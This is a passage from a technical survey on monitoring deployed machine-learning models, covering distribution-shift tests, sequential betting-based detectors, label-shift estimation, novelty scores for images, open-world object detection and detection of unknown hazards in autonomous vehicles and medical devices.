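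Rabanser and colleagues tried many summaries and tests on simulated shifts in two datasets of small images. The best summary overall was the classifier's output probabilities, tested separately for each class, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. This method detected 47% of shifts with 100 recent images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. It detected 54% of large shifts with 20 images, but needed 10,000 to reach the same rate for small shifts.

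### How many inputs a test needs

A simple formula explains most of this difference. Let d be the change in the average score, measured in standard deviations of the score. To detect the change 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate, a test of averages needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

independent inputs in each window. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% detection rate.

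| What changes | d | Inputs per window | Time at ten inputs a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every score rises by 1 standard deviation | 1 | 16 | 2 seconds |
| Every score rises by 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,570 | 3 minutes |
| Every score rises by 0.01 | 0.01 | 157,000 | 4 hours |
| One score in 10,000 rises by 5 | 0.0005 | 63 million | 73 days |

The last row could represent lost cargo that appears in one frame of 10,000. It raises that frame's score by 5 standard deviations but the average by only 5/10,000 of a standard deviation, so a shift test will almost never find it. A detector that examines frames one at a time usually will. If scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is 4 standard deviations above the mean, the detector catches about 84% of such frames and falsely flags about one normal frame in 32,000.

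A small change that affects every input is easier to detect by testing many inputs together than by checking each one separately. If every score rises by 0.1 standard deviations, a detector that used to flag 5% of inputs will flag about 6%, and nobody looking at single alarms would notice. Rabanser and colleagues saw the same pattern. With 1,000 recent images, their best method detected 84% of shifts that affected every image but only 54% of those that affected one image in ten. They suggest outlier detection for shifts that affect only a small share of images.

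### Watching a stream without piling up false alarms

A deployed system keeps producing new windows of data, and testing each one adds another chance of a false alarm. A team that runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. Sequential tests address this by accumulating evidence from one input to the next. *WATCH* (2025) traces them back at least to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in 1945.

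Many recent detection methods use imaginary bets. The software starts with a balance of 1 and must choose a bet η before it sees each new input. It then computes p, the share of reference scores below the new input's score, and multiplies the balance by 1 + η(p − ½). If nothing has changed, p averages ½, so no way of betting makes the balance grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the balance ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For α = 5%, the software raises an alarm when the balance reaches 20, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% however long it runs.

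Suppose dirt on the lens pushes every new score to the 90th percentile of the reference scores. With η = 1, each input multiplies the balance by 1.4, so the balance passes 20 after nine inputs. Real scores vary more, so detection usually takes longer.

In practice the reference scores are only a sample, so p may not average exactly ½ even without a shift. One method, the conditional conformal test martingale, allows for this by deducting a small amount from the balance with each bet. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) shows that these deductions slow the detection of late shifts, because the balance shrinks during normal operation and then has to recover. In a simulation where scores jumped by one standard deviation, the median detection delay was 24 inputs if the shift came immediately and 216 if it came after 4,000 normal inputs.

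Their solution is to divide the starting balance among many bettors, each of which holds cash until its own starting time, so a bettor that starts just after the shift has lost nothing. They tested this on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added blur, noise and similar damage. After 8,000 clean images, the new test had a median delay of 51 images, compared with 245 for the older one. The delay still grows slowly with the length of the normal period, and Liu and colleagues prove that some growth is unavoidable for any test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Classical methods such as CUSUM instead limit how often false alarms occur. They avoid the growing delay but will eventually raise a false alarm. They may be the better choice for a team that can check an alarm with little effort.

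Some tests add each new input to the reference group, so after a shift the changed inputs gradually come to look normal. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) keeps the group fixed and works out exactly how the ranks of new inputs should behave if nothing has changed, so no penalty is needed. The table shows how many badly damaged images each test needed to reach an 80% detection rate when the damage began with the first image.

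| Clean reference images | Rank test | Rank test that also measures spread | Older test with fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 40 | Not reached in 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 28 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 26 | 94 |

The older test's penalties are large here because these reference groups are very small. In simulations with 1,000 reference scores, the basic rank test needed only 10% to 23% fewer inputs than the older test.

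The test in the middle column needs a few extra images, but it also measures how spread out the scores are. The basic rank test checks only whether scores have moved up or down. When Kuang and Xia spread the scores out without moving their centre, the basic test detected almost no cases within 1,000 inputs, while the middle-column test detected nearly all of them.

More monitoring can't make up for having too few reference scores. Kuang and Xia prove a limit on the power of any test that works for every distribution. If scores are normally distributed and their mean changes by μ standard deviations, such a test with n reference scores detects the change with probability at most Φ(√n·|μ| − 1.645) at the 5% significance level, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For a change of 0.1 standard deviations, this limit is 26% with 100 reference scores and 94% with 1,000,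 even if the test runs forever.

Both new tests assume independent inputs. Successive frames from a camera on a moving car aren't independent, so a team should thin out the frames and check the false-alarm rate on long recordings of normal driving.

### Estimating the new class proportions

If a team has reason to believe that only the class proportions have changed, it can estimate the new ones without labels. Suppose a classifier correctly flags 90% of ill patients and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones. If a share π of patients are ill, the share it flags is 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π). A clinic finds that the classifier flags 62% of its patients. Then

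π = (0.62 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.6,

so 60% are ill. With 1,000 patients, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. With more classes, the same calculation uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each label to each true class. The matrix must be invertible, which for two classes means that the two rates can't be equal. A classifier that flags 50% of everyone reveals nothing about how many are ill.

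*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), about finding early signs of cancer in the oesophagus, lists three stages at which a change in how common a disease is matters: recalibrating the model's probabilities, choosing the rule that turns a score into a decision, and measuring performance.

However, the calculation assumes that the 90% and 20% still hold, and we can't confirm this from the 62% alone. The calculation could be wrong in at least two ways that would produce the same 62%.

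- **A new scanner.** This is covariate shift. Suppose its images lead the classifier to flag 40% of healthy patients instead of 20%. The true share of ill patients is then (0.62 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4), or 44%.
- **A novel disease.** Suppose 10% of patients have a disease that the classifier never learned, and it flags all of them as having the known one. The known disease then affects only about 49% of patients.

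In both cases the formula still gives 60%. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that a label-shift correction may make a model's probabilities much worse if the real cause is covariate shift.

### Naming the type of shift

Roschewitz and colleagues built a monitor that tries to identify the cause of a shift before anyone applies a correction. It distinguishes prevalence shift (their term for label shift), covariate shift and a mixture of the two. It relies on two tests with different strengths. One compares the classifier's outputs, and the other uses MMD to compare features from an image network trained without labels.

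In trials on chest X-rays, breast scans and photographs of the retina, the output test was better at detecting prevalence shift. But it detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients, and only 25% of scanner changes in a test with 250 breast exams. In the same breast-scan test, every feature-based version that used a trained network detected at least 80%. A classifier learns to ignore details that don't matter to its task, so its outputs may hardly change with a new scanner.

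When either test raises an alarm, the monitor estimates the new class proportions and resamples the reference group to match them. Then it repeats the tests.

- If the features no longer differ, it reports prevalence shift.
- If they still differ, covariate shift must be present. The monitor reports a mixture if the outputs differed before the resampling but not after it, and covariate shift alone otherwise.

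With 500 recent images, it correctly identified an average of 85% of prevalence shifts and 89% of scanner changes (for breast scans, the test used 250 exams of four images each). With 1,000 images it identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixtures.

These results are consistent with Tasche's point that unlabelled data can't separate label shift from covariate shift, because the monitor assumes that new class proportions caused any change they can explain. In the clinic where a shadow appears on 13.5% of X-rays instead of 45%, resampling to 5% ill patients reproduces the 13.5% exactly, so a monitor given only the shadow as a feature would classify the change as prevalence shift even if the true cause were covariate shift. Richer features make such a coincidence less likely. The monitor also has no category for a novel disease, which it would probably classify as covariate shift or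 a mixture.

DISC, by Jaziri and colleagues, instead tries to identify the type of unknown from a single image by adding noise to the image and removing it again. They report that with ImageNet as the normal data, a small network trained on examples of each type reached 62% accuracy, compared with 34% for a network that used the scores of all the standard detectors together. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the two networks were almost equally accurate, at 71.3% and 70.8%. The method needs examples of each type in advance and does not cover label shift.

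### Harmful and harmless shifts

Given enough data, a good test will detect changes that don't matter. At ten inputs a second, four hours of data are enough to detect a change of 0.01 standard deviations. Rabanser and colleagues found a harmless shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on objects seen from one side and tested it on views from the other. Their monitor correctly detected the change, but the classifier remained accurate.

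A team mostly wants to know whether the model still works, and it can estimate this in several ways without new labels. The simplest is to average the model's confidence, but this fails if the model has become overconfident. Under label shift, the clinic can use its estimate that 60% of patients are ill. The classifier correctly classifies 90% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones, so its accuracy should be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 86%.

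For covariate shift, a team can measure the model's error rate in each situation and weight these rates by how often each situation now occurs. Suppose a model misses 1% of pedestrians in dry weather and 10% in heavy rain. If a tenth of pedestrians are in heavy rain, it misses 1.9% overall. If that share rises to half in a wet season, it misses 5.5%. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) uses this approach with a measure of uncertainty for each situation, which also shows where data is scarce. Only the update to the new weather works without labels, because the error rates come from recorded successes and failures in the field.

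Sometimes a fault in the data causes the shift. If the recorded age of a company's customers rises, the company may have attracted older customers, or its software may have started filling in missing ages with 99. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) reproduce both kinds of change on older data with known labels, then test the model on the result. This estimates the model's current performance and how much a repair would help. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates.

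None of these methods can detect a pure concept shift, such as a new cut-off for high blood pressure, because the inputs and the estimated accuracy stay the same. Only new labels can reveal it, but labelling a random sample of about 185 inputs is enough to measure an accuracy of 86% to within 5 percentage points.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that look most typical of the new distribution. This finds harm quickly but may exaggerate it, because those inputs have changed the most. Other methods test for harm directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) counts a shift as harmful only if the model's performance falls too far below its level under normal conditions. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) applies the betting method to the risk of errors instead of to the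 inputs. Where labels arrive soon enough, these tests are preferable to input tests, because their alarms indicate that the model's performance has worsened.

### Whether to flag covariate shift or tolerate it

Researchers disagree about what a detector should do with a familiar object in unfamiliar conditions, such as a car in fog. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) counts such images as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to label them, so flagging the foggy car would be a false alarm. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) argues that a detector should flag these images too, since a change of style or image quality can also make a model's behaviour unpredictable.

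Humblot-Renaux and colleagues built COOkeD, which averages the class probabilities of three models: an ordinary classifier, a CLIP model given only the class names, and a simple classifier trained on CLIP's features. Their tests mix damaged and restyled photographs of known classes in with the normal images, and they report better detection and greater robustness than earlier methods. Mondal and colleagues instead adjust the values inside a trained network before computing a score. They compared 21 methods on novel classes and on many covariate shifts, and theirs was the only one to rank in the top three on every dataset and network. They designed both the method and the comparison, so an independent test would be useful.

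These results can't settle the disagreement, because the benchmarks reward opposite behaviour. A detector that flags every foggy image of a known class would score well in the second comparison and badly in the first. A specification should therefore state whether the detector should flag such images.

Whether to raise an alarm should depend on how accurate the model remains and on the consequences of an alarm. If a camera model is still accurate enough in light fog, stopping the car for every foggy frame would make it less useful and perhaps less safe. In thick fog the model may fail, and then an alarm is right even though every car in the scene has a known label. A team can decide how much fog should trigger an alarm by measuring accuracy at several fog densities for each task that depends on the camera, since the same fog can affect some tasks much more than others.

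It is difficult to tolerate fog and still catch novel objects with a single score. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that detectors based on ordinary classifiers have difficulty distinguishing a known class in new conditions from a class that was not in the training data. Outlier exposure can also lower the classifier's accuracy on altered images of known classes. It is safer to train the model on foggy images so that it handles them correctly, and to use a windowed test to detect when fog becomes more common or thicker than in training. This approach also needs a separate detector for novel objects, tested on both foggy and clear images.

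## Detecting novel objects

A mattress in the road may appear in only a few frames, so a monitor that compares windows of data would almost never detect it. A detector for novel objects has to score each image, or each object within an image, separately. Scoring whole images is simpler, and it is enough for the stream insects if each photograph shows one specimen. Street scenes contain many objects, and the software may fail to pick out the unknown one.

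### Scores for a whole image

A neural network classifier first turns an image into a list of features z, numbers that each respond to some visual pattern. For each class k, it then computes a logit, which is a weighted sum of the features: ℓ_k = Σ_j w_jk z_j. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1: p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_c exp(ℓ_c). Five common novelty scores use either these outputs or the features.

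| Score | Formula | What it measures | Sign of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | max_k p_k | How far the best label leads the others | Low |
| Maximum logit | max_k ℓ_k | The strength of the evidence for the best label | Low |
| Energy | −log Σ_k exp(ℓ_k) | The evidence for all labels together, dominated by the strongest | High |
| Mahalanobis | min_k (z − μ_k)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_k) | Squared distance to the nearest class average, relative to normal variation | High |
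| Nearest neighbour | Average distance from z to the m closest training examples | How isolated the image is among the training images | High |

Here μ_k is the average feature list for class k, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If the features vary independently, a feature that differs from the class average by 3 adds (3/2)² = 2.25 to the Mahalanobis score when its standard deviation is 2, but (3/0.5)² = 36 when its standard deviation is 0.5.

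The three output scores can disagree about the same image, as in this invented example with three known classes.

| Image | Logits for cat, dog, truck | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 10, 6, 2 | 0.98 | 10 | −10.0 |
| A fox | 5, 1, −3 | 0.98 | 5 | −5.0 |
| A cat beside a dog | 10, 10, 2 | 0.50 | 10 | −10.7 |

MSP depends only on the differences between logits, so it can't separate the fox from the cat, and it makes the two familiar pets look strange. The maximum logit and the energy depend on the size of the logits, so they flag the fox but not the pets. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, recommended the maximum logit because softmax removes much of the information about how strongly the features respond.

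Another approach is to give the network an extra task at which it should fail when the input is unfamiliar. Dietterich describes NavLab, a self-driving van from 1992, whose network predicted the steering angle and also tried to reproduce the camera image. A poor copy was a sign that the steering prediction should not be trusted. Modern autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, use the same principle. They are hard to tune because a network with too much capacity learns to copy any image well, including unfamiliar ones. Dietterich says that very few people can get them to work.

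### Early results with distance scores

Distance from the training data, seemingly the most natural measure of novelty, works well on tables of measurements such as petal lengths but worked badly on the features of early image classifiers. Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, trained networks on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and used the other 20 as novel classes. The table gives the average AUROC over five random choices of classes, except in the last row, which uses a single choice.

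| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.717 |
| Entropy of the class probabilities | 0.681 |
| MSP | 0.675 |
| Isolation forest | 0.510 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.441 |
| Oracle, using the same features | 0.803 |
| Oracle, using features learned from all 100 classes | 0.822 |

Neither the isolation forest nor the local outlier factor did noticeably better than guessing. An isolation forest splits the data at random until each point is alone, and treats a point as an outlier if it takes few splits to isolate. The local outlier factor compares a point's distance to its neighbours with those neighbours' distances to their own neighbours.

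The oracles are again classifiers trained on examples of the novel classes, so they estimate how well a detector could do with the same features. A better score could have raised AUROC from 0.717 to only about 0.80, and features learned from all 100 classes added just 0.02 more. The possible gain was larger on CIFAR-10, which has fewer and more distinct classes. There, the maximum logit reached 0.776, the first oracle 0.905 and the second 0.987.

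### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and a colleague looked for the reason by mapping the features of a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. Training had pulled the six known classes outward into separate clusters. Most images from the four novel classes stayed near the centre of the feature space, and others overlapped with the known clusters. Outlier methods detect points beyond the edge of the data, but these novel images lay in the middle of it. The novel images also activated fewer features, with about six above 1 on average, compared with about ten for known images.

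According to the familiarity hypothesis, a classification network detects novel objects by the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. If the network has never learned elephants, an elephant gets low logits because the elephant's head doesn't activate the features of any known animal. The trunk and tusks don't affect the logits, because training didn't require the network to learn features for them.

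The researchers tested this with photographs in which someone had outlined each object. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including birds and trains, and held back seven others, including cats and buses. Then they blurred the object in each known photograph and left the background sharp. Any feature whose value changed must have depended on the object. If a feature's value fell, they called it a presence feature, because it responds to something visible on the object.

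A logit can fall because familiar parts are missing, so presence features with positive weights respond more weakly. It can also fall because presence features with negative weights respond more strongly, as would happen if the network had learned to treat a trunk as evidence against "cow". Only the second would be a response to something new. In the novel photograph with the lowest maximum logit, missing familiar parts lowered the logit by 6.2 and evidence against the class lowered it by 0.1. Across all 857 novel photographs, missing familiar parts accounted for nearly all the variation in the score. Dietterich reports similar results for vision transformers.

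The hypothesis predicts specific mistakes. Suppose the logit for "elephant" gains 4 from a trunk, 3 from the ears and 2 from the legs, and the detector flags any image whose maximum logit is below 6.

- An ordinary elephant scores 9, and the detector accepts it.
- An elephant with wings also scores 9, because the wings activate nothing that counts for or against "elephant". The detector accepts it too.
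- An elephant with its head behind a tree scores 2, so the detector raises a false alarm about a familiar animal.
- An elephant standing beside an unknown animal scores 9, and the unknown animal goes unnoticed.

The blurred photographs tested for false alarms, since a blurred object is much like a hidden one. The detector's AUROC for separating novel objects from known ones was 0.67 when the known objects were sharp and 0.54 when they were blurred.

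The hypothesis also suggests that giving the network more features would help. In another experiment with CIFAR-100, the researchers used ten known and ten novel classes. Training on the other 80 classes as well, and then ignoring them when computing the maximum logit, raised AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89. A team can often do the same, because labelled pictures of related things are usually easier to find than pictures of the unknowns.

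The evidence is strong for the maximum logit in networks trained on a limited set of classes, but weaker for distance scores in general. The Mahalanobis score did poorly in these experiments, with an AUROC of 0.60 on CIFAR-10 against 0.88 for the maximum logit. However, it did very well on novel classes with the vision transformer in the BROAD benchmark. Dietterich concludes that detecting true novelty, such as the wings, requires distances or a model of which features occur together. Either would work only if the network has features that respond to wings.

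### Close and distant novelties

In 2021, Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes were also better at detecting novel ones, with a correlation of 0.95 across several small image sets. On one of these, TinyImageNet, careful training alone raised the AUROC of MSP from 0.58 to 0.83. A well-trained classifier using the maximum logit roughly matched the best specialised methods. Krumpl and colleagues later found that the link between accuracy and novelty detection has limits with newer training methods.

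Vaze and colleagues also measured how much harder it is to detect a novel class when it resembles a known one. For birds, they compared species by visible attributes such as bill shape. The maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.88 on the novel species least like the known ones and 0.79 on the more similar species. On ImageNet, where they measured similarity by position in a tree of categories, the figures were 0.79 and 0.73. Increasing the number of novel classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.006, a much smaller effect than that of similarity.

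In *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, Lang (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for classifiers' tendency to confidently mistake close novelties for known classes. According to the familiarity hypothesis, this happens because a new species of stonefly, for example, has nearly all the features of its known relatives and so produces a high maximum logit, whereas a leaf has few of those features.

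Testing a detector on novel objects very unlike the known classes therefore reveals little about how well it detects those that resemble them. The insect classifier's detector could have rejected leaves and trash but still accepted most new species. Its developers would need to test it on new species from the same families as the known ones.

### Checking an object's parts

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn their features from much more varied data, but De la Jara and colleagues found that the best way to score these features depends on the set of classes. Novel objects that closely resemble known ones are still difficult for any score that summarises the whole image, because the summary can hide a small local difference. Scoring small patches separately makes the detector more sensitive, but also more easily misled by noise and background.

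*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents CoOD, a method that works at an intermediate level, the parts of an object. It needs no further training of the vision-language model.

1. A language model lists the visible parts of each known class, such as the body and handle of a basket.
2. The software finds each part in the image and blurs everything else, so that the background affects the result less.
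3. A first score measures how well each part matches its description. A bucket may have the same outline as a basket, but the texture of its body is different.
4. A second score compares the arrangement of the parts with that in a small set of normal images. A cup may have parts like those of a basket, but its handle is in the wrong place.
5. The final score is a weighted sum of the two.

Checking many parts makes it easier to tell known objects from close novelties. Suppose the software recognises each part of a known object 90% of the time and each part of a close novelty 60% of the time. With four parts, a rule that requires at least three matches accepts 95% of known objects and 48% of novelties. With 16 parts, a rule that requires at least 13 matches accepts 93% of known objects and 7% of novelties. These figures assume that errors on different parts are independent. A shared background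 makes the errors less independent, so the method blurs the background.

The paper reports that CoOD reduced the false positive rate by about 55% on CUB, the bird species dataset. That is a large gain on the kind of novelty that whole-image scores handle worst, though the result comes from the method's developers. CoOD depends on a good list of parts. Wings would not be on the list for an elephant, so the winged elephant might still go undetected unless the wings disturbed the arrangement of the other parts.

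### When the unknown object gets no box

A whole-image score is little use on a busy street, because familiar cars and people can keep the maximum logit high even when a novel object is present. Driving systems instead use object detectors, models that draw a box around each object they find and label it. Each box can then have its own novelty score, but an object the detector doesn't box gets no score.

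Object detectors sometimes give an unknown object a known label. *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, by Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, showed this with models trained on 20 classes that did not include elephants. One model labelled elephants "cow" with a score of 0.96 and "horse" with 0.93. In other cases, the detector treats the unknown object as background and draws no box around it. Many detectors have a background class for this purpose, which engineers train on image regions that contain no labelled object.

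The usual measures can hide the second error. Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024), in *Open-set object detection*, point out that FPR95 covers only the objects a model has already found. Suppose a test drive passes 100 unknown objects. The model draws boxes round 40 of them, and the novelty score flags 36 of those 40. FPR95 is 10%, which looks good, but unknown recall, the share of all unknown objects that the system finds and marks as unknown, is only 36%. A specification for a road vehicle should include unknown recall.

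Training can teach a model to ignore particular objects. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) distinguishes unlabelled objects in the training images from objects absent from those images. If the training images contain unlabelled builders' skips, the model learns to treat skips as background. Ammar and colleagues found this problem in a widely used benchmark, which trains models on 20 labelled classes and tests them on 60 more. Many of the training images contain objects from the 60 "unknown" classes. Results on such a benchmark may not apply to an object that no training image contains, such as a Onewheel. Before training, a team should search its images for unlabelled objects that could matter and label them or exclude those regions.

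### Deciding what counts as an object

To measure unknown recall, a team first has to decide what counts as an object. A whole-image classifier doesn't have this problem, because it has to make a decision about every image. In a street scene, it isn't clear whether a detector should draw a box round a tree, a building or the tyre of a parked car. Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022) argue in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* that detecting every unknown object is therefore an ill-defined task that nobody can evaluate properly.

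They propose limiting the task to unknown members of a known group. For example, a system trained on some traffic signs should find all other traffic signs and may ignore everything else. They can then use average precision, a standard measure that reaches 100 only if a model finds every object without false detections. In their tests, the best method scored 52 on known traffic signs but only 10 on unknown ones. For unknown animals, a specialised method scored 33. A simple rule, which marked a box as unknown if its best class score was not much higher than its second best, scored 42. These results are from 2022, but they show why the definition matters, since the specialised method had looked strong under measures that didn't count the unknown objects it missed.

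Ammar and colleagues extended the idea to several groups with OpenImagesRoad, a set of about 228,000 road images. It has 50 known classes and 113 unknown ones, which are mostly rarer members of the same groups. They reserved the images that contain unknown objects for validation and testing.

The restriction to known groups suits traffic signs better than obstacles. A mattress on a motorway may not belong to any group the designers included, and this type of test would count detecting it as an error. For a car, a more useful definition of an obstacle is anything it could hit or that could move into its path. The domain analysis should supply such a definition before anyone labels the test images.

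### Open-world detectors

Research on open-world detection aims for models that mark unknown objects and later learn them as new classes. Recent work starts from open-vocabulary detectors, which find whatever a user names in words. A user could add "Onewheel" to the list of names, but not an object that nobody has thought of. *From Open Vocabulary to Open World* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that these detectors tend to mislabel a novel object as the nearest named class if the two are similar, and to miss the object if it is unlike any named class.

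Their remedy treats the two cases separately. For distant novelties, it creates an artificial class called "unknown". Vision-language models represent each word as a vector, so the method takes the vector for "object", w₀, and subtracts part of the average direction of the known classes, w̄:

w_unknown = w₀ − α · w̄ / ‖w̄‖

The constant α controls how much to subtract. The result roughly means "an object, but not much like a car, a person or a bicycle". When engineers add a class, the average changes, and so does the "unknown" class.

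To detect close novelties, the method trains a small extra module for each known class. The module learns to place examples of its class near a reference point and everything else far away. If the main model labels an object "car" but the car module places it far from its reference point, the software rejects the label.

The paper reports much higher unknown recall than earlier methods on two standard benchmarks, and the best results on a new benchmark built from nuScenes, a driving dataset. The main model stays unchanged, so it can still find objects by name. A team should still measure close and distant novelties separately, because different parts of the method handle them and either could fail alone.

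### Predicting silent misses

An object detector can also miss a familiar object, such as a pedestrian half hidden by a van. It then reports nothing, so there is no low score to serve as a warning. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to predict such misses. They ran an object detector on about 64,000 photographs containing people and marked each one unsafe if the detector missed anyone.

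The monitor compares the detector's internal features for an image with those from DINO, a general vision model trained on images without labels. Two small networks convert the two sets of features into vectors of 64 numbers, and are trained to make the vectors similar for safe images and different for unsafe ones. The monitor rejects an image if its two vectors point in different directions. Two random vectors of this length rarely point the same way, so the monitor should also tend to reject inputs that neither model can handle.

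On new photographs of the usual type, the detector found 64.3% of people without a monitor. With the monitor set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of people in the images the monitor accepted. When the best standard novelty score in the comparison was used instead, the figure was about 65%. These results support the argument that novelty and failure are different things, and that a monitor trained on failures can predict them better than a novelty score can.

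The new monitor's advantage was smaller on unfamiliar kinds of image. Across six types, including cartoons, tattoos and bad weather, it averaged 34.2%, compared with 32.8% for a nearest-neighbour score. The nearest-neighbour score did better on sketches. The new monitor led in bad weather, which matters most for a car, but only by about three points (71.4% to 68.3%).

The detector still missed about 15% of the people in accepted images. The monitor doesn't locate people the detector may have missed, so the system needs a safe response to a rejected image. The system's specification should also limit how many images the monitor may reject. The monitor was trained only on missed people and gives no direct protection against unknown objects, because nobody labelled the unknown objects that the detector missed.

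### Finding obstacles by shape or depth

A car can avoid an obstacle without identifying it. Lidar measures the distance to surrounding surfaces by timing the return of laser pulses, and a pair of cameras can estimate that distance from the difference between their images.

1. Convert the distances into points in three dimensions.
2. Fit a smooth surface to the points that belong to the road.
3. Group nearby points that stand more than a set height above this surface, such as 15 centimetres.
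4. Report each group as an obstacle, whatever its class.

The method needs no examples of mattresses or Onewheels. Its main limit is the sensor's resolution. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically, they are about 7 centimetres apart at 20 metres and 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres. At 50 metres, a box 20 centimetres high would return only one or two rows of points, which are hard to distinguish from noise. In *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) name sparse and incomplete scans as a main difficulty of working with 3D data. They also note that shape gives a detector information that a flat image lacks, and that combining cameras with 3D sensors can make a system more reliable.

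Shape alone doesn't show whether an obstacle matters. The method would report a drifting plastic bag and miss a patch of ice, which has no height. It also can't predict how an object will move, which often depends on what the object is.

Combining the two approaches solves part of this problem. The depth method finds a region that contains something solid, even if the object detector drew no box there, and a classifier then scores that region. If the maximum logit is high and belongs to "car", the planner can predict that the object will move like a car. If all the logits are low, the planner should treat the region as an unknown obstacle and leave extra room.

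### Matching the method to the novelty

The table gives a starting point for each case, which a team should then test on its own data.

| Novelty | Method to try first | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| A distant class in a picture of one object, such as a sofa in a dog-breed app | Maximum logit or energy, or a distance score if the model learned from varied data | An absurd label, sometimes with high confidence |
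| A class close to the known ones, such as a new insect species | Training on extra related classes, then a part-based score | A plausible but wrong label, and perhaps a known class that becomes unexpectedly common |
| A known object with added or rearranged parts | A part-based score that checks the arrangement | A normal label and a normal score |
| An unknown obstacle in a street scene | Depth or shape, then a class score for each region | The lidar reports something solid where the camera model draws no box |
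| A person whom the object detector misses | A monitor trained on earlier misses | No box, until the person is closer or in clearer view |

None of these failures sets off an alarm by itself, so the team has to inspect accepted inputs as well as the alarm log. If one accepted image in 100 contains a novelty that the detector missed, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one such image. For street scenes, the team can search more efficiently by starting with moments when the lidar and the camera model give conflicting results, then adding a random sample to find objects that both missed.

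## Detecting unanticipated hazards

Inspecting accepted images can turn up objects that a novelty detector missed, but some dangers don't appear in any image. Suppose a car's brakes have lost three quarters of their force. The camera records an ordinary road. The car is travelling at 20 metres a second when its software applies the brakes at half strength, and a second later it has slowed to 19. Both speeds are ordinary, but with sound brakes the car would have slowed to 16. If it later has to stop from 20 metres a second, full braking will take 100 metres instead of 25.

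A detector that scores readings one at a time can't detect a change in the relation between braking and slowing, because each reading is normal on its own. In other cases, the car responds correctly to its controls but makes a dangerous decision, such as steering into one hazard to avoid another. To detect either kind of hazard, a monitor has to track what the system does and what happens next.

### Checking the system against its own dynamics

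One approach is to predict how the system should respond to each command and raise an alarm when it responds differently. Maity, Banerjee and Gupta (2023), in *Detection of Unknown-Unknowns in Human-in-Loop Human-in-Plant Systems*, apply this to systems in which a person both gives commands and is part of what the machine controls, as with an insulin pump. They model the user and the machine together because unexpected behaviour may come from either.

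Banerjee and Gupta, two of the same researchers, later developed a more general version in *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems* (2026). They use "unknown unknowns" for scenarios that are absent from development and testing and that change a system's dynamics without shifting the distribution of its data. The coefficients ω of the equations that govern the system change, while the distribution of its sensor readings, P(x), stays about the same. An ordinary anomaly changes P(x) but not ω. This definition is narrower than "unanticipated hazard", which also covers dangerous novel objects and bad decisions by a system whose dynamics are normal.

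A fault that occurs "without shifting the distribution" may leave the distribution of each signal unchanged but still change their joint distribution. Suppose a technician crosses two wires in a drone, so that it rolls left when its controller commands a roll to the right. If left and right rolls are equally common, separate histograms of the commands and the rolls look the same as before. But a command of +10 degrees used to go with a roll of +10 degrees and now goes with one of −10, so the distribution of the pairs has changed. Any detector that works from recorded signals, including Banerjee and Gupta's, needs some difference of this kind. Testing each signal separately can miss the fault completely, so tests should examine how signals relate to one another over time.

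### Eight benchmarks and two flaws in scoring

Most detectors for sensor recordings look for readings that are unusual compared with the training data. In *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, Banerjee and Gupta found that most public test sets suit such detectors, because the anomalies in those sets shift the distribution. They therefore built eight new benchmarks. The training data in each contains ordinary anomalies but no unknown unknowns, and the test data contains both. Six use simulations of drones, F-8 aircraft and automated insulin delivery. The other two use real recordings, one of a blocked drug-delivery tube and one of brain activity during epileptic seizures.

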